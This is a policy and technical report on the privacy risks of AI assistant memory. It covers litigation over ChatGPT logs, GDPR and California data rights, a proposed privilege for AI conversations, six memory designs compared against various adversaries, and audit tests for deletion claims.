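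The plaintiffs did receive a different set of chats, drawn from the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. They had asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein agreed on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the judges relied on the smaller number of chats, the removal of identifiers and an existing order restricting how the parties could use them. Stein also gave users' privacy less weight than that of people who were secretly wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.

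OpenAI's expert found only 24 word-for-word reproductions of articles in those 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's side of the argument. Abu-Fadel's *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (2026) reports that Microsoft turned over 8.2 million Copilot conversations in the same litigation and counted 59,545 that shared at least 16 words in a row with the plaintiffs' news content. The judges did not limit the ChatGPT sample to matches because conversations without copying could support OpenAI's fair use defence. As a result, lawyers gained access to millions of conversations written by people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Removing names may not have hidden all of those people, since it takes only a few facts to identify someone.

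In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The accusations included deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. As of 2 November the court had still not ruled on the main copyright questions, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

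OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days had always included an exception for legal duties. The order was consistent with that promise, but it applied the exception to millions of people who had done nothing to cause it. When they deleted a chat after 13 May 2025, it disappeared from their account, but a copy stayed on OpenAI's servers. Designers should treat every retention period as a minimum and expect that once a lawsuit begins, prompt deletion can look like destroying evidence. The court could have included the Enterprise and Edu chats too, but no order can preserve data that the operator never stored or has already erased.

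### Rights under European and Californian law

Under the EU's GDPR, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Whether a new use is compatible depends on its link to the original purpose, the setting in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data are, the likely consequences and any safeguards. An assistant that stored an allergy for planning dinners could probably use it to warn about a restaurant, but not to help an insurer set a premium. EU regulators have long said that a purpose as vague as "improving users' experience" is usually not specific enough.

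The two exceptions to this limit are the user's consent to the new purpose and a national or EU law that authorises it. The second matters most for the population-register cases, where the state itself wanted the change.

The GDPR also prohibits using data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and similar subjects unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that this prohibition covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. A note about low-fibre meals might therefore count as health data once an assistant stores it with a record of regular hospital appointments.

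Users can have errors corrected and can demand erasure, although the company may keep data it needs for legal claims. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) points out that these rights are easier to apply to an assistant's memory than to a trained model, because memory is usually stored in a searchable form linked to a person. The paper gives the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks where to buy sponge cake for a friend. If the assistant concludes that the user no longer has the allergy, that conclusion is inaccurate personal data under the GDPR.

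Data protection by design may be the most useful rule for someone choosing an architecture. It requires companies to build safeguards into their systems, taking account of cost and available technology. By default, companies must process only the data each purpose needs, and limit how long they keep it and who can access it. An operator that turns on a full history for everyone should have to explain why a shorter one would not be enough. Opal's low estimated cost would also make it hard to argue that keeping memories unreadable to staff is too expensive.

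California gives residents rights to see, correct and delete their data. It also treats inferences as personal information when they are used to profile someone, so a user can ask to see what the assistant concluded about them as well as what they typed. But the state does not count the transfer of data in a merger or bankruptcy as a sale, though the new owner must give notice before using the data in a materially different way.

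OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024. OpenAI completed 98% of them "in whole or in part", a figure that combines full and partial completions. Jarin and colleagues found that all five assistants they tested could still reveal deleted facts, so a completed request doesn't prove that nothing remains. A regulator could require operators to pass such a test and fine those that fail.

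### A privilege for conversations with AI

Courts already protect some conversations, such as those between clients and their lawyers, so that people can seek help without creating evidence against themselves. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed similar treatment for conversations with AI, and OpenAI said it was urging policymakers to adopt it. A law would have to settle who may waive the protection, whether it ends when someone plans a crime, and whether it covers a summary that the assistant wrote.

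Judges are applying older rules to chatbot conversations. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) cites a Washington Post survey that found at least 12 court cases over two years in which such conversations were used as evidence. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant had used an AI tool to organise his thoughts before talking to his lawyers. The FBI found the resulting documents on devices it seized from his home. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that none of the 31 documents was privileged (Gibson Dunn, *AI Privilege Waivers*). One of his reasons was that the AI company's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' conversations, so the defendant could not expect them to be confidential.

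In June, New York state Justice Rhonda Fischer ruled the other way, blocking a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit because they were protected legal research and preparation for litigation, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). Because the ruling protects work on a legal case, it would not obviously help someone who had asked ChatGPT about an illness or a marriage.

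Even a broad legal privilege would leave most of the profile's risks in place. It would keep conversations out of court, but the operator could still use them for ads or sell them along with the company, and thieves could still steal them. Investigators could also still read chats for leads, unless the law restricted seizure too.

### The case for secrecy by statute

US census law is a better model because it restricts the data's holder as well as the courts. The Census Bureau may use people's answers only for statistics, and an employee who discloses them can go to prison for up to five years. The Supreme Court held in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982) that even local governments disputing their population counts could not obtain the Bureau's address lists through litigation. A similar law for assistants could allow memories to be used only to serve the user who created them. It could also bar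 searches for users by attribute, bind any company that bought the stored memories, and keep users' chats out of lawsuits that don't involve them.

Unlike any technical design, such a law could also punish an employer for using a leaked diagnosis, compensate the person harmed and give an engineer a legal reason to refuse an improper order. It would protect users who know nothing about encryption. Statutory secrecy can restrain even the government, as in the IRS case, where a judge used it to stop the transfer of taxpayers' addresses.

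The same case shows the main weakness, because immigration officers already had tens of thousands of addresses by then and no ruling can make an official forget an address. Enforcement also depends on somebody discovering the misuse, which took more than sixty years for the 1943 census list. The legislature that grants secrecy can also withdraw it, as Congress did in 1942. Constitutional protection is harder to remove, but judges decide how far it extends, and three of the nine in *Chatrie* would not have applied it at all. Lawmakers can also narrow European rights. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, partly to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data.

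Strict secrecy also has drawbacks. The news organisations needed chat logs to test OpenAI's claims about its product, and a family that blamed a chatbot for a death would need them too. If the company could cite its users' privacy to withhold every log, it would be protecting itself. A good statute would let users release their own records, including to sue the operator, and would let courts examine samples under strict conditions. Those exceptions would need to be defended against later litigants who tried to widen them.

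The strongest reason not to rely on secrecy laws alone is that repealing them also removes protection from what people chose to type while those laws were in force. The operator answers a demand for data under the law that applies when the demand arrives. A time limit on storage therefore matters even while the law is strong, because it reduces what a later repeal could expose.

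## Comparing six memory designs on the same tests

How much a theft, a sale or a repealed law exposes depends on what the operator has stored and whether it can read it. Imagine an assistant with 10 million users and 50 stored facts about each, or 500 million facts in all. Each memory belongs to an account with an email address. For every user, 14 of the facts contain something sensitive or identifying, such as a diagnosis, an address or an employer's name. One of the users is the nurse with ulcerative colitis. The company could build this memory in six ways:

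- Readable profile: the operator keeps all 50 facts on its servers and can read them.
- Approved notes: the operator keeps only ten short notes that the user has approved, and deletes each after 90 days.
- Redacted memory: the operator keeps all 50 facts but has placeholders for the 14 sensitive or identifying values, which stay on the user's phone.
- Enclave memory: the operator keeps all 50 facts encrypted, and the user's devices lend the key to an enclave for each request.
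- Device memory: the facts and a small model both stay on the phone.
- Noisy interface: the operator keeps the readable profile, but connected apps see only differentially private answers, with a lifetime ε of 2 for each protected fact.

The readable profile and the noisy interface also keep old chats. The other four designs can't keep readable chats on the server, because anyone could then get the same facts from the chats.

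Five parties want information. A thief has the nurse's password but not the nurse's phone. A meal-planning app that the nurse connected requests a dinner every day for a year. A court orders the operator to produce the nurse's records, a government wants a list of everyone in a minority group, and another company buys the operator. The table assumes that every protection works as intended.

| Design | Thief | App | Court | Government | New owner |
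|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable profile | All 50 facts and old chats | A year of meals that fit the illness | All 50 facts and old chats | A list, from one search | 500 million facts |
| Approved notes | Ten notes | Meals that fit the notes | Ten notes | A list of members whose notes reveal the trait | 100 million notes |
| Redacted memory | 50 facts, 14 with gaps | Meals that fit whatever the placeholders don't hide | 50 facts, 14 with gaps | A rough list, from clues in the wording | 500 million facts, 140 million with gaps |
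| Enclave memory | Nothing without a key | A year of meals that fit the illness | An encrypted file and connection times | No list | Encrypted files |
| Device memory | Nothing | A year of meals that fit the illness | Account details | No list | Account details |
| Noisy interface | All 50 facts and old chats | Three weakly tailored meals, then generic ones | All 50 facts and old chats | A list, from one search | 500 million facts |

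The noisy interface improves on the readable profile only against the app. If one person in 500 has ulcerative colitis, the app's initial estimate of the chance that a user has it is 0.2%, and a year of answers can raise that to 1.5% at most. Enclave and device memory stop the government and the new owner from reading the store but don't limit what the app learns from the answers. If the thief also has the unlocked phone, none of the six designs hides anything that the nurse can see.

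In December 2026 a US federal judge ordered OpenAI to release ChatGPT records linked to the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). With enclave or device memory, a court would have to get the contents from the person or their phone. The person would usually know about the demand and could contest it. But if the phone is lost or its owner has died, people with a good claim to the evidence might never get it.

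### Applying the six tests

The next table applies the six questions from the history of population registers. The last column gives the assumption that matters most for each design.

| Design | Can someone search it by trait? | Does it lead to a name? | Can the holder change its purpose? | Could totals alone enable harm? | Can someone destroy it in time? | Does it leave out unneeded facts? | Main assumption |
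|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable profile | Yes | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes | Only with the operator's help | No | The operator, its owners and the law stay trustworthy |
| Approved notes | Yes, for current notes | Yes | Yes, for current notes | Yes | Expiry has already removed most of it | Mostly | Every copy expires |
| Redacted memory | Partly | Yes, through the account | Yes, for the redacted text | Partly | The user can destroy the hidden values | No | The detector catches everything revealing |
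| Enclave memory | No | To an account, but not its contents | Only by changing public code | Only if the enclave's code counts users | Yes, by destroying every key | No | The chips and code are sound, and outsiders check them |
| Device memory | No | Yes, for someone holding the phone | Only by changing the app | Only if the app reports counts | Yes, by wiping the phone and backups | No | The phone is secure and the app uploads nothing |
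| Noisy interface | Yes | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes | Only with the operator's help | No | Apps have no other route to the facts |

The noisy interface does no better than the readable profile on any of these tests. Enclave and device memory do well on most of them but still keep all 50 facts, so a failure would expose them all.

### When an assumption fails

The approved-notes design fails gradually if the operator can no longer delete notes. Suppose users approve ten new notes every 90 days and a court orders the operator to stop deleting. After a year, the operator would have about 50 notes per user, as many facts as the readable profile holds. According to Willison in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the 2025 order against OpenAI covered even supposedly temporary chats.

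Redacted memory always leaves some details exposed. If the detector misses one value in ten, 14 million sensitive or identifying details stay readable on the server. A buyer who received the rest of the text without account names could also identify some people from it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), language models matched pseudonymous profiles that belonged to the same person. At best, they found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were right. Those tests used online posts, which may contain more or less identifying detail than a redacted memory.

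Enclave and device memory can fail suddenly. If the operator released a version that copies memories, and 7 million users opened the assistant before anyone noticed, the operator would have 350 million readable facts. The code log and outside researchers matter because they shorten the time before someone notices.

The noisy interface can fail through bad accounting. Kim and colleagues removed safeguards from their system one at a time. When the program counted memories that bore on two protected facts in only one ledger, the true total ε was 4 instead of 2. Without a cap, the total reached 5.33 after 16 requests. For the nurse, these errors would raise the highest probability the app could assign to the protected fact from 1.5% to 10% and 29%, respectively.

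The readable profile needs no technical failure. A new owner or law is enough, and it exposes all 500 million facts at once.

### A list that is half wrong

Suppose the government's target group makes up 1% of users, or 100,000 people. A language model reads every readable profile, finds 95% of the group and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The resulting list contains 95,000 members and 99,000 non-members, so slightly more than half of the names are wrong.

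Such a list can be dangerous despite its errors, because it cuts the number of people to investigate from 10 million to 194,000 and still includes 19 out of 20 members. If officials then checked the names against a second source with the same error rates but independent mistakes, 90,250 members and only 990 others would remain. A surname or a visit to the person's home might serve as that second source. A second model reading the same chats wouldn't work as well, because it would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

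Officials may also act on flagged records before checking them. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security expanded SAVE, a tool for checking immigration status, so that states could run their voter rolls through it. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica reported that Missouri told local officials to bar flagged voters temporarily before anyone had confirmed the results. A later correction cut the list for St. Louis County from 691 people to 133. Homeland Security also refers voters flagged as noncitizens for possible criminal investigation. The Washington Times (2026) reports that SAVE was right in 98% of the records that staff reviewed in 2025, but with so many searches, a small drop in accuracy means thousands more citizens have to prove their status.

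The people on a list often have to correct it themselves. In Denton County, Texas, SAVE flagged 84 voters, and 12 proved that they were citizens. The county removed those who didn't send proof by the deadline, though its elections administrator feared that some were eligible. Citizens can show a passport or certificate, but no document can show that someone isn't gay or doesn't hold a political opinion.

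Refusing to discuss the trait may not keep someone off the list either, because a refusal can expose some people and mislabel others. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, noncitizens declined to discuss their citizenship 19 percentage points more often than other users.

Others may use a list without caring whether it is accurate. According to Seltzer and Anderson, anti-Tamil rioters in Sri Lanka in 1983 apparently used lists made from voting and tax records to find their victims' homes and businesses.

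Shortening the memory protects members of the group more reliably than it protects everyone else. If only one member in five has an approved note that reveals the trait, the same search would find 19,000 of them. The number of people wrongly flagged would fall only if the model also made fewer mistakes with less text. If it still flagged 1% of everyone else, 84% of the people on the list would not belong to the group.

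### Who loses most when memory is weaker

An assistant's average score can hide poor results for some users, just as accurate figures for large areas in the 2020 census hid large errors in small ones. Suppose 95% of users need eight remembered facts and 5% need 30. A limit of ten facts would meet 97% of needs, averaged across users, but only a third of the needs of the 5% who depend on memory most.

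Many of those users will have a disability or chronic illness. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about AI assistants. Seven welcomed memory because it saved them from explaining their needs again. The researchers regard memory as an accessibility feature for people who type slowly. They warn designers who weaken it to protect privacy to consider which users will be worse off. The interviews can't show how common these experiences are, especially since most participants were used to technology.

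Each way of weakening memory has a different drawback. Expiry makes people repeat themselves. Coarse notes may omit details an assistant needs to give usable advice, such as recording "limited mobility" for someone who can't stand. Assistants already make such mistakes with exact information. One told a participant with muscular dystrophy to get up and take a walk. Random errors would make these mistakes more frequent. Device memory most disadvantages people with old phones, which can run only the weakest models.

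Heavy redaction can leave memory with no benefit. When Kim and colleagues replaced every protected memory with a placeholder, their classifier could no longer detect the protected condition. But the Qwen model scored 0.39 on suitable personalisation, lower than the 0.43 it scored with no memory.

Dropping the diagnosis but keeping the exact need should reduce the assistant's usefulness less. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 people, six of whom first described giving the assistant an instruction, such as to avoid asterisks that a screen reader would read aloud. Participants mostly named a diagnosis for medical tasks, or when they expected the assistant to know what it implied.

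An assistant can also read less for each answer without storing less. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) describes a memory system that picks out relevant passages. The system scored 10.4 percentage points higher than a model that received the full history, while using about an eighth of the text. Too much memory can also be a nuisance. After one interviewee mentioned that a caregiver helped with drinks, the assistant added a reminder about loosening the bottle cap whenever it suggested water.

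Strong privacy protections can also make people willing to use an assistant. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents would prefer an AI to a human for reading sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI if a technology company received the images.

### Who should choose

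Users should decide what the assistant remembers about them, because they know what they need and have to repeat whatever it forgets. A prompt after every message is a poor way to ask them. Four of the eight interviewees who discussed such a control didn't want it, and one explained that nobody can predict when a fact will become relevant. Users would find it easier to choose which areas of life the assistant may remember, for how long, and who can see the notes.

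Individual settings shouldn't determine whether the operator can search everyone's memories. If most users accept a memory store that the operator can read, a government can use it to make its list, including thousands of people flagged by mistake. The operator should rule out such searches for all users, or the law should require it to.

The company also shouldn't decide alone how much loss of usefulness is acceptable for each group. According to *SafeTab-P* (2025), the Census Bureau set accuracy targets for population groups in advance and required its method to meet them for one set of detailed tables on race and ethnicity. An assistant's designers could set similar targets for people who use screen readers or manage a chronic illness, with help from those users.

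The designers then have to measure the results, because intuition about who is worse off can be wrong. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) calculates that setting counts to zero when the added noise makes them negative tends to overestimate the size of small minorities. A survey office that used those counts to allocate interviews would interview more people from these groups.

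### A combined design

None of the six designs is good enough alone, but a service could combine the best parts as follows.

1. The assistant stores needs rather than diagnoses, in areas that the user has approved. Notes expire after 90 days unless the user marks them as lasting, and there is no fixed limit on their number.
2. Sensitive notes stay on the user's devices, with an encrypted backup. The operator stores the other notes encrypted, and only an enclave can read them, with a key from the user's device.
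3. For each task, a small trusted program selects the notes the model may use. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) states a sensible rule for this, that an assistant should use private information only when the task needs it and the user has authorised it.
4. Exact values reach a form without passing through the model. In *AOHP* (2026), an experimental system for personal devices, the assistant submits its request with a placeholder, and a trusted program fills in the real address or card number. This would let an assistant book an appointment without knowing the clinic's name.
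5. A connected app receives only text that the user has approved for it. The operator uses differential privacy for statistics about many users, with a limit on how much each person contributes, and not for personal answers.

Lin and colleagues describe SP-Mem, a system that works partly like this, revealing exact values only when a task needs them and the user agrees. They tested it with synthetic personas and simulated consent, so the results don't show how real people would respond to requests for consent.

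Suppose users keep ten notes on average, two of them sensitive. If the enclaves failed completely, the operator could read at most 80 million ordinary notes instead of 500 million facts. The thief with the password would get nothing without a key. The government would have no list unless someone changed the public code or the app. The meal-planning app would know that the nurse prefers low-fibre meals and could still guess why. A thief with the unlocked phone could read the ordinary notes but would need a fingerprint for the sensitive ones.

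### What an auditor should demand

An auditor needs test results from the running service, because an operator's description of this design proves little. The auditor should decide before testing what would count as a failure.

| Claim | Evidence | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expired and deleted notes are gone | Unique facts planted in test accounts, then a search of disks, logs, indexes and backups with full staff access and all the keys, plus matching accounts that never had the facts | The search finds a planted fact, or the assistant reveals more than in the matching accounts |
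| Nobody can search users by trait | An attempt by the most privileged staff to find 100 test users with a planted trait among 10,000 | Their list does better than chance |
| The enclave runs the published code | A copy rebuilt from the source, and test devices that connect to altered and outdated servers | The fingerprints differ, or a device sends data |
| The app uploads only what it should | A comparison of every release with its source, and recordings of its network traffic | An unexplained upload |
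| Connected apps get only approved text | A simulated year of requests to pairs of accounts that differ in one unapproved fact | A classifier can tell the pairs apart |
| Weaker memory doesn't fail the people who need it most | Results for each group, against targets set with its members | Any group misses its target |
| Legal demands concern named people | A log of every demand, with the number of accounts and how the demand identified them | A demand picks out accounts by trait |

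The auditor should also ask what searches the operator could run if someone ordered it to. After the first known warrant for ChatGPT data, Stanford CIS (2025), a research centre at Stanford Law School, asked whether OpenAI could search all accounts for a particular prompt, and how far back the search could go.

A clean result also doesn't prove that every note was deleted. If an auditor plants 300 independent facts and finds none after deletion, the true survival rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, or 800,000 out of 80 million notes. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 planted facts, which software can easily generate. The auditor should repeat the tests whenever the operator changes the model, the app or the enclave code, and before any sale of the company is complete.
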